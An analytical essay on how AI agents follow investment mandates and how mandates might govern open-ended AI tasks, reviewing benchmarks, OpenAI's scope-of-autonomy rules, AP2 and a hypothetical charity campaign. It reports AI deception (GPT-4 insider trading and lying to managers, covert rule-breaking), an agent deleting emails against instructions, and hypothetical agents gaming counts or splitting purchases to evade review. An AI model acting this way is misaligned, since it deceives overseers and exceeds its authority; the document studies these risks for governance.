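Testing whether a model follows a mandate by itself requires looking at its proposals before any compliance software corrects them. In *OpenPM*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to invest $1,000,000 in large US companies under a "balanced" mandate, which allowed at most 20 companies and at most 10% in any one of them. All 90 raw proposals obeyed both limits, and in 24 of them the largest holding was exactly the 10% maximum.

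The models did worse with a limit they couldn't see directly. OpenPM also caps each holding according to how easily the shares trade, and its software had to cut at least one position in 37 of the 90 proposals. Cai and colleagues reasonably don't count these cuts as disobedience, but the cuts are a good reason to keep the software. The researchers also warn that other models or tighter mandates might produce breaches of the visible limits. The 90 proposals were all for the same decision date, so the test is narrower than it might seem from their number.

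OpenPM can also start from a description such as "a cautious retiree", which a language model converts into numerical limits. If the model's confidence in its reading is low, the system flags the mandate and applies the balanced limits. This is an odd default for a cautious retiree, because the balanced limits allow twice as much in a single company as the conservative ones. The system's compliance report could then show no breaches even though the client would not have chosen those limits.

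### Mandates made of adjectives

*FINPERSONA-BENCH* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, 2026) tested mandates that describe an investor's character and aims. The study gave 18 language models a cautious, balanced or aggressive profile. Each model traded one invented asset for 200 simulated days. The market stayed flat, crashed or formed a bubble. Some agents had only the profile, while others also received a short reminder of their mandate with each day's market data.

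In the flat market, Safder and colleagues measured the gap between the portfolio's cash share and a target of 100% for the cautious profile, 50% for the balanced one and 20% for the aggressive one. The daily reminder reduced the average gap from 39 to 34 percentage points. It brought the cautious profile closer to its target in 17 of the 18 models and the balanced profile closer in 11, but moved the aggressive profile further from its target in 16.

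The wording of the reminders probably explains much of this. The cautious one tells the agent to protect its capital and avoid unnecessary risks. The aggressive one tells it to buy when the trend is up, sell when the trend breaks and "not hesitate". In a market with no real trend, an agent that obeys the aggressive reminder will trade on noise and so move away from the 20% cash target.

Neither the profiles nor the reminders mention the cash targets. The cautious profile even lists index funds, bonds and leading companies as preferred investments, yet the scoring treats anything other than 100% cash as a deviation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 10% in cash under this profile, and 27% with reminders. That is a very poor score, but a human manager with the same instructions might well have invested some of the money too.

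A small follow-up test supports this reading. Safder and colleagues replaced the personality descriptions with two sentences that included the cash target, and tested three models. All three kept exactly 100% in cash under the cautious mandate, with or without reminders. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harm from reminding the aggressive agent also disappeared. Together with the OpenPM result, this suggests that current models follow a simple number well, and that much of their apparent disobedience comes from instructions that omit it.

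Reminders had mixed effects in the other markets. In the crash, they reduced the average maximum drawdown from 26% to 23%. In the bubble, they lowered the score for trading in line with the asset's true value (from 86 to 78), partly because they discouraged agents from buying while the asset was still cheap. When a client repeats a mandate every day, agents do more of whatever it encourages, even if that behaviour no longer suits the market.

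### Does a mandate fade?

Safder and colleagues explain their results differently. They argue that a mandate loses influence as market information accumulates over a long run, which they call "mandate salience decay". Their main evidence is from the crash, where the gap in losses between agents with and without reminders was about 4.4 times as large in the last 50 days as in the first 50.

This explanation doesn't fit their definition of the agent without reminders. They define it as "stateless", with each decision depending only on the fixed profile and that day's market data. If so, the model has no more text to read on day 200 than on day 1, and no accumulated context makes the profile less prominent. Elsewhere they write that the agent receives the profile only once, at the start of a session, which sounds more like one long conversation. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and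 the explanation holds only if the second is right.

The gap could also grow without any fading, because the portfolio carries over from day to day even if the conversation doesn't. Suppose an agent starts with everything in cash and invests 1% of its remaining cash each day. If prices don't change, the share left in cash after *n* days is

0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 61% after 50 days and 13% after 200. The agent gets further from a 100% cash target every day, although its behaviour never changes.

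Maximum drawdown is similar because it can only stay the same or get worse as a run continues. Market conditions also change during a run. In the crash scenario, the first 50 days are part of a gradual decline and the last 50 come after the panic, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of time.

A better test would vary the amount of earlier conversation while keeping the portfolio and the market the same. Fading is still plausible, since Safder and colleagues cite other research in which models followed instructions less well as their context grew. In their control experiment, with one model in the flat market, adding irrelevant text as long as the reminder had little effect. This supports the narrower claim that the reminder's content matters more than its position.

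### Building the rules into training

Another approach is to train an agent to comply with an investment mandate. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Each agent, which is not a language model, divides a portfolio every day among five equity funds, three bond funds and two commodity funds.

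The mandate has six rules: a cap on concentration, a floor and a cap on equities, a floor and a cap on bonds, and a floor on commodities. The thresholds depend on whether a separate statistical model classifies the market as "bull", "bear" or "crisis". Equities must be at least 40% of the portfolio in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio can always comply.

Yıldız and colleagues trained the agents on data up to 2020 and tested them on data from January 2021 to May 2026. The last column of the table gives the Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for the risk each method took by dividing its average return by the volatility of its returns. Results for the trained agents are averages over five training runs.

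| Method | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on returns alone | 96.2% | 116% | 0.76 |
| The same, but told the market state | 97.9% | 92% | 0.69 |
| Trained with a penalty for breaches | 33.4% | 59% | 0.74 |
| Trained with the rules built in | 4.8% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Equal amounts in all ten funds | 7.2% | 70% | 0.88 |
| Simple program that applies the rules | 0% | 58% | 0.80 |

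The agents trained on returns alone weren't given the mandate, so it would be misleading to call them disobedient. Their breaches show that an agent pursuing returns won't comply by accident. Giving them the market state didn't help. On average, they held 55% in equities in bull markets and 68% in crises, although the mandate required them to hold more in bull markets than in crises.

A penalty for breaches is a poor model of a hard limit, because the agent learns to breach when the expected gain is larger than the penalty, such as when the penalty is equivalent to 0.10 percentage points of return and a breach is likely to earn 0.15.

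The more successful method adds a separate term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary training loss − λ log *P*

Here *P* is the estimated probability that the agent's own choice satisfies all six rules. The software estimates it by sampling eight portfolios around the agent's preferred one and scoring each against the rules. The added term is zero when *P* is 100%. With λ set to 1, it is 0.7 when *P* is 50% and 3.0 when *P* is 5%. This is still a weighted trade-off in form, but training can move the agent's choice directly towards the permitted range, even before the agent has learned from noisy daily rewards that breaches lower those rewards.

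A breach rate of 4.8% is still about 12 trading days a year, far too many for a hard limit. Increasing λ further didn't help, as the rate levelled off near 5%. In crises, when the equity cap matters most, the agents broke the mandate on about 25% of days, though this varied widely between training runs. About a third of these breaches came from delay in recognising that the market had changed. Yıldız and colleagues conclude that a real portfolio would still need software to block forbidden trades, and that their training would mainly reduce the number it had to block.

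The mandate itself accounts for part of the lost return, because share prices rose over the test period and the rules limited equities. The simple program in the last row of the table helps to separate this part from the loss caused by the training method. The program starts with equal amounts in all ten funds and changes them only as the rules require. It complied every day and earned 18 percentage points more than the agent with the rules built in. On this evidence, a client with these six rules would do better to enforce them with ordinary code.

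The fixed portfolio broke the mandate on only 7.2% of days, which makes the trained agent's 4.8% look less impressive. The agent responded to crises, when the fixed portfolio was always in breach, but it was worse than the fixed portfolio at keeping to the limits the rest of the time.

A perfect compliance record can also be a bad sign. When Yıldız and colleagues rewrote the rules so that the permitted ranges overlapped more, breaches fell to zero, but the agent almost stopped reacting to the market. The spread in its equity share across the three market states fell from 26 percentage points to one. The agent had settled on a portfolio that satisfied the rules in every state, which they call the "safe-harbor effect". A client paying for an agent that responds to changing markets would get a nearly fixed portfolio, much as a closet indexer's customers pay for active management and get something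 close to an index fund.

### Can an AI agent check compliance?

Firms could also use AI agents to check portfolios. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) gave language models invented portfolios, some with deliberate violations, and asked them which limits each portfolio broke. The easier mandates had caps such as 8% in one company and 30% in one industry, while the harder ones added limits on tracking error, turnover and sensitivity to the market. In a related task, the models had to propose trades to bring a portfolio back within its mandate.

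| Task | No outside help | Procedures written by the model | Expert procedures and working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the breaches | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Propose trades to restore compliance | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averages over eight models, excluding one that failed every task. They include partial credit, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean that the models judged 78% of portfolios correctly. Some scores are low because models ran out of turns or returned their answer in the wrong format, not because they misread a limit. A firm would still have to treat a missing answer as a failed check.

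When Bek and colleagues repeated the tests with different agent software that made the tools easier to use, the average score with expert help on all the risk-management tasks was 0.79, up from 0.49 in the main experiment. The set of models was slightly different, so the software may not explain the whole gain. The study also cannot separate the benefit of the written procedures from that of the code, because the models without expert help had neither.

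An ordinary program can check whether a holding exceeds 8%, and it will be right every time if its data are correct. An AI agent might be more useful for checks that ordinary code can't easily make. At Western Asset, for instance, it could have read the offering documents and noticed that they barred certain pension plans from buying the security. FinSkillBench's mandate tasks don't test this, since they supply the limits and holdings as structured data.

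### Faithful execution of the wrong instructions

Kurz and colleagues divide the loss from a poor recommendation according to where the mistake occurred. A disclosure loss arises when the client leaves out something relevant. A translation loss arises when the manager turns the client's information into the wrong instructions for the AI. An execution loss arises when the AI departs from those instructions.

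Let *F* measure how good a choice is under the client's true mandate, with all the facts known. The total loss is then

*F*(*a*<sub>0</sub>) − *F*(*a*<sub>X</sub>) = [*F*(*a*<sub>0</sub>) − *F*(*a*<sub>D</sub>)] + [*F*(*a*<sub>D</sub>) − *F*(*a*<sub>T</sub>)] + [*F*(*a*<sub>T</sub>) − *F*(*a*<sub>X</sub>)]

where *a*<sub>0</sub> is the best choice with full information, *a*<sub>D</sub> the best choice given what the client disclosed, *a*<sub>T</sub> the best choice under the manager's instructions and *a*<sub>X</sub> the AI's actual recommendation. The brackets are the losses from disclosure, translation and execution, in that order. The equation is true by definition, since the middle terms cancel. Its use is in showing which relationship to repair. One of the losses can be negative if two mistakes happen to offset each other.

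Kurz and colleagues give the example of an entrepreneur who has €4 million from selling a business and may have to make a large payment within a year. There are three possible portfolios. The overall score is the return score multiplied by the liquidity score.

| Portfolio | Available within a year | Return score | Liquidity score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €0.4 million | 9 | 2 | 18 |
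| B | €1.2 million | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| C | €2.0 million | 3 | 9 | 27 |

If he owes €0.2 million, B is the best choice. If he owes €1.8 million, only C provides enough cash. Suppose he owes €1.8 million but tells the manager about only €0.2 million. The AI recommends B, and when the bill arrives he is €600,000 short. The AI has followed its instructions, and a test of its calculations would find no errors.

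A more intelligent AI wouldn't solve this by better calculation, because it would have the same information about him as about a client who really does owe €0.2 million. Kurz and colleagues prove that if two clients supply identical information but need different portfolios, no rule based on that information alone can guarantee the best choice for both. The AI could recommend C to everyone, but clients with small debts would then get a portfolio that scores 27 instead of one that scores 36. It would do better to ask about other debts, or to wait for evidence of them.

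Now suppose he really does owe only €0.2 million, but the manager's instructions count liquidity twice. B's score becomes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and C's becomes 3 × 9 × 9 = 243, so the AI recommends C. Under his true preferences, B scores 36 and C scores 27, so the translation loss is 9. If the instructions had been right and the AI had recommended A, the execution loss would have been 18. Testing the AI against its instructions can detect only the execution loss.

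In a simulation with four invented clients, each with an original and a revised debt, Kurz and colleagues deliberately introduced mistakes into the instructions, which the software followed exactly. When the instructions left out the clients' debts, two of the eight recommendations had too little cash. When they left out the manager's costs and staffing limits, two recommendations needed more supervision than the firm could provide. Giving the client's interests too little weight relative to the manager's changed four recommendations, but all four still satisfied every constraint, so a compliance check would have passed them.

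They also tested AI agents under 32 information conditions, using three styles of instruction for each, and the agents reached the specified decision all 96 times. The agents had calculators and software that checked their evidence, so the test doesn't show how models perform unaided. It does suggest that when a task is this well specified, carrying it out may be the smallest part of the problem.

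The same division helps interpret the other experiments. The missing cash targets in FinPersona-Bench and OpenPM's default to balanced limits are both translation problems. The training method of Yıldız and colleagues reduces execution losses but provides no way to check whether the six rules suit the client.

Correct disclosure, translation and execution don't guarantee a good result. Kurz and colleagues followed their recommendations through 2022, using actual interest and exchange rates alongside invented growth figures. On average, the clients ended up about €78,000 worse off than they would have with a simple cash service. Five-year yields had risen by about 2.9 percentage points, but the plan's worst case allowed for a rise of only 1.5. A conformance test would have found no fault in the AI, because the error was in the assumptions everyone had accepted.

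### When a breach is profitable

Unlike these experiments, an early study gave an agent the chance to profit from a breach and then hide it. In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had OpenAI's GPT-4 trade shares for an imaginary firm. The firm's managers pressed GPT-4 for better results and disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 received a tip about a coming merger, often traded on it, and usually gave the managers a different reason for the trade.

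GPT-4 is an old model, so its behaviour is a poor guide to how often current models would do this. In 2024 Apollo Research reported that several newer models also sometimes deceived their overseers when this helped them pursue a goal. In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI found that special training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%, though some of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. A limit enforced by software outside the agent's control doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, but a soft target does, because the client has to trust the agent's explanation for missing it.

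### What a simulation can establish

Simulations allow comparisons that nobody could make with human managers. Researchers can replay the same crash with and without a reminder, or change only one fact about a client. They can also know an asset's true value, because they set it. This makes simulations good for finding weaknesses, such as an aggressive mandate that encourages pointless trading or an agent that settles into one safe portfolio.

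They are much less useful for proving that breaches are rare. If a model had a 3% chance of breaking a limit each time it proposed a portfolio, and the proposals were independent, the chance of seeing no breaches in 90 would be

0.97<sup>90</sup> ≈ 6%

A clean record over 90 proposals, like OpenPM's, is too short to rule out a 3% breach rate with confidence, and that rate would mean seven or eight breaches a year for an agent that traded every day. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the proposals shared a decision date and much of their evidence. The record would also be a weaker guide after a change of model, and developers now replace their models every few months.

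In a simulation, the researcher also decides what the client really wants. This lets the researcher score the agent, but it removes the hardest part of the suitability duty, which is finding out what a client has forgotten to mention. An invented client has a detail such as consultancy income only if somebody thought to include it.

Another problem with historical data is that a language model may have learned from its training data how those markets turned out. OpenPM avoids this by testing its models on a period after their training data end, but that period lasted only two months. A live trial would also avoid it. Proving skill might take decades, but the client could count breaches of hard limits from the first day.

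## What would a mandate for an open-ended AI task contain?

Ang and colleagues could govern their AI agents with an investment policy statement because investors had already worked out what one should contain. A charity that wants an AI agent to recruit volunteers has no standard form to copy. AI companies have begun to publish rules and technical standards that cover part of what such a form would contain, but they designed most of them for bookings, purchases and software work.

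### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company intends its models to behave. Since September 2025, it has required an AI agent to have an agreed "scope of autonomy" for tasks that involve many steps and real-world actions. OpenAI has updated the document twice since October 2025, most recently in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these provisions.

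The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or affect, and when it must stop and ask. The Spec recommends recording the scope in a form that software can check, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest finishing time. Every scope has a shutdown timer. When it runs out, the agent must stop until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent passes work to other agents, they must keep to the same scope.

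In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London and gives the dates, the neighbourhood and the account to charge. The agent replies with a proposed scope that adds a $4,000 budget, non-stop flights and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, and it asks for corrections before it books anything. Without this proposal, the user might have thought of a budget only after seeing the bill. But she can't tell from a $4,000 cap whether a $3,900 trip is good value. She would need a comparison, such as what her colleagues pay for the same journey, and the Spec doesn't require one.

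The agent must stay within the scope even when leaving it seems to be in the user's interest, and only the original user or developer can approve a change. Investment mandates have the same amendment rule. Within the scope, the agent must follow the intent of its instructions as well as their wording, and avoid irreversible side effects where it can. It must not pursue its own goals or treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal. These rules cover some of what a manager's duties of care and loyalty cover, but a company's description of how it wants its product to behave isn't a legal duty to the user.

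The Spec therefore has counterparts to a mandate's purpose, limits, amendment rule and end date. It has no benchmark or overall measure of risk. It tells the agent when to ask but doesn't require regular reports.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The protocol lets a shopping agent prove to merchants and payment companies that a user authorised a purchase, using proofs called mandates. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds, each with an open version for conditions set in advance and a closed version for a single purchase. Older accounts such as *Agents of Commerce* list three mandates, which version 0.2 has replaced.

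| Mandate | Open version | Closed version |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, which the merchant checks | Acceptable merchants and items | One specific order |
| Payment, which payment companies check | Price range, total budget, dates, payees and means of payment | One specific amount, for that order |

Suppose a user wants to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent states what it thinks she wants, and she approves the open mandates, perhaps with a fingerprint, on a screen that no language model may control. When the price drops, the merchant signs an order, and the agent signs closed mandates for that order with its own digital key. The merchant then checks the order against her conditions, and the company that supplies her card details checks the payment. Both checks must use ordinary code, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker.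 If the purchase goes through, signed receipts record it.

This is the closest existing match to an investment firm's pre-trade checks, and it is stronger in one respect, because the checks take place outside the agent's own organisation. Its weakness is that the merchant checks whether the order contains the right items, and the merchant wants the sale. A dishonest merchant would leave signed evidence for a later dispute, but the protocol doesn't specify who would then have to pay.

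Each condition in a mandate must come with an algorithm for testing it. AP2 gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for at most $1,000. The price limit is easy to test, but "near the main stage" has to become a list of acceptable tickets. If the merchant is unsure what would satisfy the user, it can bring her back to decide. The protocol doesn't cover how the agent works out what she wants, so a valid mandate can still authorise the wrong purchase, which Kurz and colleagues would call a translation loss.

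AP2 handles hard limits, record-keeping and expiry well. It recommends that an open mandate last no longer than the task needs, and the sample mandate in its documentation lasts one hour. AP2 lacks the soft targets, benchmark, risk measure and regular review that a three-month campaign needs, though a single purchase hardly needs them.

### Delegation contracts

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a more general framework for tasks that people and AI agents hand to one another. They distinguish open-ended delegation from "atomic execution", in which an agent follows strict specifications for a narrow task.

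Before work starts, the two sides agree on the agent's role, its resources, how often it will report and how someone will verify the result. The contract includes penalties for breaches and allows renegotiation if outside events change the task. An agent with little record of reliability gets spending caps and mandatory oversight, while a trusted one works with little intervention. An agent's permissions end automatically if its reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. When an irreversible and important task goes wrong, the system must stop the agent or call in a person.

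This covers more of a mandate than either OpenAI's rules or AP2, especially reporting and changes to the agent's authority over time. But Tomašev and colleagues also want delegation to depend on precise verification of the outcome. If a result is too subjective or expensive to verify, the system should divide the task into smaller parts until someone can check each one. This suits software that has to pass tests, but a campaign to recruit volunteers could pass every check, placing each advertisement correctly and delivering each email, without recruiting anyone.

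The business owner may never be able to verify her manager's skill, but she can still delegate under an investment mandate because she can measure the portfolio's risk and compare its return with a benchmark. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that hard-to-verify work needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. They discuss how to balance cost, quality, privacy and uncertainty, but they don't offer a benchmark or combine the risks into one figure.

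Widening an agent's authority as it earns trust has its own risks. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks. A 2026 CFA Institute blog post, *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?*, warns of "governance drift", in which a firm loosens an agent's limits to reduce overrides and never tightens them again. The post gives its author's opinion, not the Institute's.

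The author proposes that a firm approve an agent's limits and escalation triggers through the same channels as an investment policy statement. The firm should also separate the people who can change the agent from those who run it, so that no single team can quietly give it more freedom. This advice covers who approves and amends a mandate and how a committee should review it, but leaves the objectives, benchmark and limits themselves to the firm's existing policy. A charity would have to write that policy from scratch.

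### A mandate for a volunteer campaign

Suppose a charity with ten branches gives an AI agent $20,000 and three months, from 1 September to 30 November, to increase the number of first-time volunteers. The agent will work for five branches chosen at random, and the other five will serve as a comparison. The next table shows a draft mandate beside the investment clauses it is based on, most of which come from the business owner's mandate. The last column shows which of those clauses the charity can easily adapt.

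| Clause | Investment mandate | Charity's mandate | Ready equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Outgrow inflation over ten years | Recruit first-time volunteers who will keep helping. "First-time" means completing a shift during the campaign with no earlier shift in the charity's records | Yes |
| Permitted actions | Buy and sell shares and bonds | Buy advertising and other recruitment services, send messages in the charity's name, hold recruitment events | Yes, but less precise |
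| Forbidden actions | Borrow to invest | Pay or mislead volunteers, contact anyone under 18, bypass background checks, edit volunteer records, recruit from the comparison branches' areas | Yes |
| Hard limits | 50% to 70% in equities; at most 5% in one company | $20,000 in total; $2,000 per purchase without approval; two messages per person | Yes |
| Soft targets | CalPERS's active risk limit, which staff may exceed if they explain why | Half of new volunteers return within four weeks; cost below $300 per additional volunteer | Yes |
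| Comparison figure | Benchmark of 60% equities and 40% bonds | Last autumn's count at the same branches, adjusted for the change at the other five | **No** |
| Overall risk | Tracking error of at most 4% | None, only separate limits | **No** |
| Reporting | Quarterly report; notice of a 10% fall | Weekly report; same-day notice of any breach, a fifth complaint in a week or any complaint about personal data | Partly |
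| Amendment | Only the client | Only the charity's board, in writing; the agent may propose changes | Yes |
| End date | Usually none, but the client can end the mandate | 30 November, when the agent loses access to money and email | Yes, from AI rules |
| Open choices | Fiduciary and suitability duties | Follow the purpose as well as the wording, and ask the director about anything she would probably want to decide herself | **No legal equivalent** |

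Several of these clauses can be enforced outside the agent's control. The finance officer can give it a payment card that declines any purchase above $2,000 and stops working after 30 November. The volunteer manager, not the agent, can count the volunteers. This separation provides some of the protection of an independent custodian and prevents the kind of editing that hid the risks at Structured Alpha.

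The $2,000 threshold is a compromise. If the director had to approve every $50 advertisement, she would face up to 400 requests and might soon approve them without reading them. OpenAI gives the same warning about scopes that require permission for trivial actions. At $2,000, she sees only the largest purchases. The agent could still split a $3,000 purchase in two to avoid review, so the clause should treat linked payments to one supplier as a single purchase.

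### The missing benchmark

The charity can't judge the campaign by its raw count, because some people would have volunteered anyway. The comparison branches help to estimate how many. If *A* stands for the number of first-time volunteers at the campaign branches and *B* for the number at the others, with 0 for last autumn and 1 for this one, the estimated gain is

gain = *A*<sub>1</sub> − *A*<sub>0</sub> × (*B*<sub>1</sub>/*B*<sub>0</sub>)

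Suppose each group of branches had 200 first-time volunteers last autumn. This autumn the campaign branches have 300 and the others have 220. The gain is

300 − 200 × (220/200) = 80

The campaign therefore cost $250 per additional volunteer, not the $67 that the agent could report by dividing the budget by 300.

The estimate is rough. If people sign up independently, its standard error is about 32, so a gain of 80 is probably real but a gain of 40 could easily be chance. In practice people volunteer with friends and colleagues, which makes the numbers vary more. The charity also gets only one comparison from the campaign, whereas an investor can compare a portfolio with its benchmark every day.

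The agent can also influence the comparison, whereas an investment manager can rarely influence a large index. If the agent persuades someone to join a campaign branch instead of a comparison branch, *A*<sub>1</sub> rises by one and *B*<sub>1</sub> falls by one. With these figures, the measured gain rises by two, although the charity has gained nobody. The mandate therefore bans recruiting from the other areas, but an online advertisement may still reach people who live there.

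A good investment benchmark is also something the client could have bought instead. The comparison branches show roughly what would have happened with no campaign, but not what another recruiter would have achieved with $20,000. To learn that, the charity would also have to pay for an ordinary campaign at some of its branches.

### The missing measure of risk

Tracking error puts very different investment decisions on one scale, because an analyst can estimate the risk of each from market prices. The charity's agent might waste money, annoy supporters, leak personal data or help someone unsuitable get work with vulnerable people, and there are no market prices for comparing these harms.

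The charity could assign a dollar value to each complaint, such as a $100 loss. That might help the director compare two advertisements, but the figure would be her own judgement, and she couldn't tell from the campaign's results whether it was wrong. The worst harms are also too rare to estimate from three months of data. A leak with a 1% chance of happening would probably never appear in the weekly reports, however serious it would be.

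The charity therefore has to limit each kind of harm separately. But an agent could still spend almost the whole budget, message every supporter twice and cause four complaints a week without breaching any limit. The CFA Institute post describes a similar problem in which a portfolio gradually becomes too concentrated although no single trade breaks a limit. It recommends that committees regularly review how often an agent operates near its limits. The charity's board could do the same each month, but it would have to decide for itself how often the agent may do so.

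### Three proposed actions

In its third week, the agent is considering a $1,500 online advertisement for Saturday shifts at the campaign branches. The mandate permits advertising, the price is below $2,000, and the purchase would bring total spending to $7,500. If the advertisement describes the work honestly and targets the right areas, the agent may buy it without asking. The director might have preferred a different photograph or a newspaper advertisement, but she has delegated those choices.

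The agent then finds a company selling the email addresses of 4,000 local adults for $1,200, and plans to send each adult one message. No clause forbids this, because the purchase is a recruitment service, the price is below the approval threshold, and nobody would receive more than two messages. AP2 wouldn't stop it either if the open mandates allowed this seller and product, because the protocol checks what the agent buys, not how it uses the purchase.

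But these people never agreed to hear from the charity, and the agent can't take back the messages. If one recipient in 200 complains, the charity gets 20 complaints, four times the number that triggers a same-day notice. The notice would limit the harm only if the agent sent the messages in small batches and stopped after the first complaints. Contacting people this way may also be illegal, depending on where they live and how the seller obtained their addresses.

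Buying the list resembles the business owner's manager buying shares in the company that pays her consulting fees. It passes every numerical test, but someone who understood the client would hesitate. The last clause in the table requires the agent to ask the director, but it works only if the agent recognises that the director would want to decide. Tomašev and colleagues class an external email as irreversible and recommend stricter controls on such actions, which is another reason to ask. The board could ban purchased lists, but the agent might then collect addresses from local clubs' websites, or pay a company to send the message to its own customers.

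At the end of the campaign, the agent reports 300 first-time volunteers. The volunteer manager finds that 40 of them had worked shifts years earlier. The agent argues that people who had been away so long are effectively new. But it can't count them, because the purpose clause excludes anyone with an earlier shift in the records, and only the board can change that definition. The correct count is therefore 260, which cuts the estimated gain from 80 to 40 and doubles the cost per additional volunteer to $500, well above the soft target of $300. The agent may miss that target if it explains why.

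The definition can't exclude everyone who would have volunteered anyway. Suppose the agent persuades 30 people who had planned to start in January to work their first shift in November. All 30 are first-time volunteers under the mandate, and many may return within four weeks, so the campaign meets its targets more easily, but the charity has gained only about two months of their help. In November, it wouldn't be able to tell this from its records. The director could ask new volunteers when they had intended to start and watch for a drop in new volunteers in January, but she would still have to judge how much of the agent's success came from people starting earlier than planned.

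## Which conditions of the investment precedent do AI agents lack?

The charity's draft mandate had no ready equivalent of a benchmark, a measure of overall risk or a fiduciary duty. Investment mandates also depend on unwritten conditions. A client can usually sell what her manager bought, the manager has a career to lose, both know roughly how a decent manager behaves, and thousands of managers seldom make the same mistake on the same day. AI agents may lack any of these conditions, though some matter less than they seem to and others have substitutes.

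### A price for the result

Suppose the charity asks an AI agent for a five-year strategy rather than for volunteers. The charity has no comparison branches for a strategy and nothing obvious to count, so the director can only read the document and decide whether it convinces her. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that when a goal is hard to express as a measure beforehand, it is usually hard to measure afterwards too.

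Investment returns are a poorer measure than they look. The business owner can reliably measure her portfolio's risk, but not her manager's skill. That is a good reason to worry less about scoring the quality of an AI agent's work and more about the lack of a way to measure its risk. Still, market prices limit how long a bad investment result can pass for a good one. An independent custodian's statement will show that a portfolio has lost half its value, whereas a bad strategy drawn up by an AI agent can look sensible for years.

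A director who lacks a good measure of success may get worse results if she rewards an agent for whatever she can count. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers give AI systems to employment contracts, and draws on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on skills that the tests don't measure, so a flat salary may be better. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each first-time volunteer has a reason to spend the whole budget on advertising and nothing on helping new people settle in. The director might do better to use the count only in her own review and leave it out of the agent's goal.

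### Actions that nobody can take back

If the business owner's manager buys the wrong shares, she can usually have them sold the same day at a small loss plus a trading fee, but the charity can't recall 4,000 emails. A disclosure is even harder to undo, because nobody can make the other side forget it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested AI agents that bargain on a person's behalf. A single sentence revealing the worst price the person would accept erased everything a simple rule-based agent would otherwise have gained for them. The 17 language models in the test revealed this price in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model.

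Investments aren't fully reversible either. Selling a share prevents further losses but doesn't recover past ones, and Woodford's investors couldn't sell at all. Mandates therefore limit assets that are hard to sell and require approval for the largest commitments. An AI agent's mandate could likewise classify actions by how hard they are to undo. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), recommends requiring the user's consent for certain high-stakes actions but not for every action.

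A principal can also make some actions reversible, for example by holding outgoing emails for an hour or keeping deleted files for a month. She shouldn't rely on an instruction alone. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported in February 2026 that it had deleted emails from her inbox anyway. If she had given the agent permission to read emails but not to delete them, it couldn't have deleted any, even if it ignored her instruction.

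### Something to lose

A manager who breaks a mandate may lose fees, their licence and their reputation. Kolt groups the usual ways of controlling agents into incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and argues that all three may fail with AI agents.

Bonuses and fines work on people because people want money. They don't work on software unless someone trains it to pursue money, and an AI agent that pursued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its principal, which is the problem that agency law tries to solve. Incentives also can't prevent failures caused by incompetence. Monitoring is difficult because AI agents can do more, and work faster, than people can check, and AI monitors may share the agents' weaknesses. Enforcement relies on dismissal, legal penalties and disgrace, which need not deter software, and dismissing an agent may be expensive for a principal whose business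 depends on it.

But clients need many of these arrangements only because human managers have interests of their own. In He and Xiong's model, for example, the client pays a bonus because the manager would rather not do the research. An AI agent without that reluctance doesn't need the bonus. This argument is sound as long as the agent has no competing aim.

The companies that provide AI agents do have money and reputations to lose, and they can be sued, but their incentive is much weaker in any individual case. A manager with 40 clients who pay equal fees loses 2.5% of the firm's income when one leaves, while an AI company with millions of customers would hardly notice losing the charity. It would notice a fault that affected thousands of customers or got into the newspapers, so its concern for its reputation protects users fairly well against common and visible faults. Users have much less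 protection against an agent that misjudges one client's circumstances, which is the mistake the suitability duty is meant to prevent.

### Custom fills the gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After training, a vase appears in the robot's path. The reward depends only on boxes, so the robot ignores the vase and knocks it over. A human worker whose contract didn't mention vases would walk around it. She knows that her employer would blame her for breaking it, and that a court might treat care for the vase as an implied term of her contract.

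She would also know when to make an exception, such as when the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think programming a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. A machine would instead need to predict which actions people would condemn and count that condemnation against those actions when choosing what to do.

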